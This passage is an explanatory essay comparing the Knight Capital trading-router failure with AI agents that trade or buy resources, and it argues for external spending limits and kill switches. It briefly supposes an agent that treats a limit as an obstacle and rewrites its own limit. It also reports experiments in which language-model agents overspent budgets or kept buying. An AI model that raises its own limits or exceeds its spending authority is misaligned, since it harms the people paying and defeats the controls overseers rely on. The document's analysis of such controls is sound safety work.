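The Market Access Rule already applies to orders that a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person, a router or a language model made the decision. A broker that let an AI agent trade without an automatic limit would therefore repeat Knight's violation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists the SEC's rule, FINRA's guidance and the EU's MiFID II among the regimes that require measures such as pre-trade limits, kill switches and detailed records for algorithmic trading.

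Guidance written specifically for AI agents is less developed. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve revised its guidance on the risks of banks' models in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, though broader risk-management duties may still apply. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents on brokers' platforms making similar trades at the same time. The warning and the questions show concern but impose no new requirements. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

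The existing rules leave two gaps. A broker's limit may be far higher than what a customer meant to let an agent risk. The Market Access Rule does not apply to an agent that buys warehouse stock or computing power, so the company using the agent has to set its own limit.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act very fast or take irreversible actions. In Knight's case, staff could not stop the router quickly, and the exchange let most of the trades stand. This is a strong reason to check an agent's total commitments each time before it makes a new one, instead of relying on people to intervene or reverse the damage.

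### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Power Peg pursued no goal and could not reason about its limits, so Knight's failure is not evidence about an AI system that treats a limit as an obstacle. Unlike Power Peg, an agent that can write code or change settings might be able to raise its own limit. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* proposes that the part of a system that chooses trades should be unable to change the limits. That is sensible, but the Knight case does not show whether this separation would stop a capable agent from changing its limits.

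Reasoning ability can also make an agent safer. A language model could read an e-mail saying "Power Peg disabled", or see an unexplained position of several billion dollars, and ask a person for help, but operators cannot rely on it to do so. In the *TradeTrap* experiment, the adaptive agent kept buying even though its cash presumably fell with each purchase, which was a clue that the reported holding of zero was wrong.

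The two kinds of failure also have different causes. Knight's fault was a disconnected counter, which an engineer could have found in the code and repaired. When a language model overspends, the cause is usually a tendency acquired in training. Nabi and colleagues gave the model the same instruction in every run with a stated budget, and it stopped early in some and continued to the ceiling in others. Developers can test such a model many times and still not be sure it will stop in the next run. The case for external limits is therefore stronger for AI agents than it was for Knight's router, where a correct counter would have worked every time.

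### How writers on AI governance use the case

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) present the Knight case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* as an early form of the failures they expect from AI agents. Their figures match the SEC's. They call the 97 e-mails "automated alerts", but Knight had not designed them as alerts.

Their explanation is less accurate. They group Knight with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software acted on one faulty sensor's reading, and conclude that no system should take an important action on "a single unverified input". That rule fits the aircraft better than the router, whose incoming orders were genuine and would have passed a second check. The router lacked information about the results of its own actions.

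Darapaneni and colleagues recommend checking every server after an installation, removing unused code, handling alerts properly and automating rollbacks. The first three would have helped, but an automatic rollback would probably have repeated the staff's mistake of removing the new code from the seven updated servers. They omit the fill count and the limits on exposure, the two controls that matter most for an agent that can spend money. However, their proposed framework for governing AI includes a "budget and breaker" function, which is close to what Knight needed.

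Power Peg was not retrying failed orders, because its orders had succeeded. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, a paper about data storage, nonetheless lists Knight among failures that it attributes to systems retrying operations and making the original problem worse. A limit on retries after errors would not have stopped Power Peg, and it would not stop an AI agent that keeps making successful purchases.
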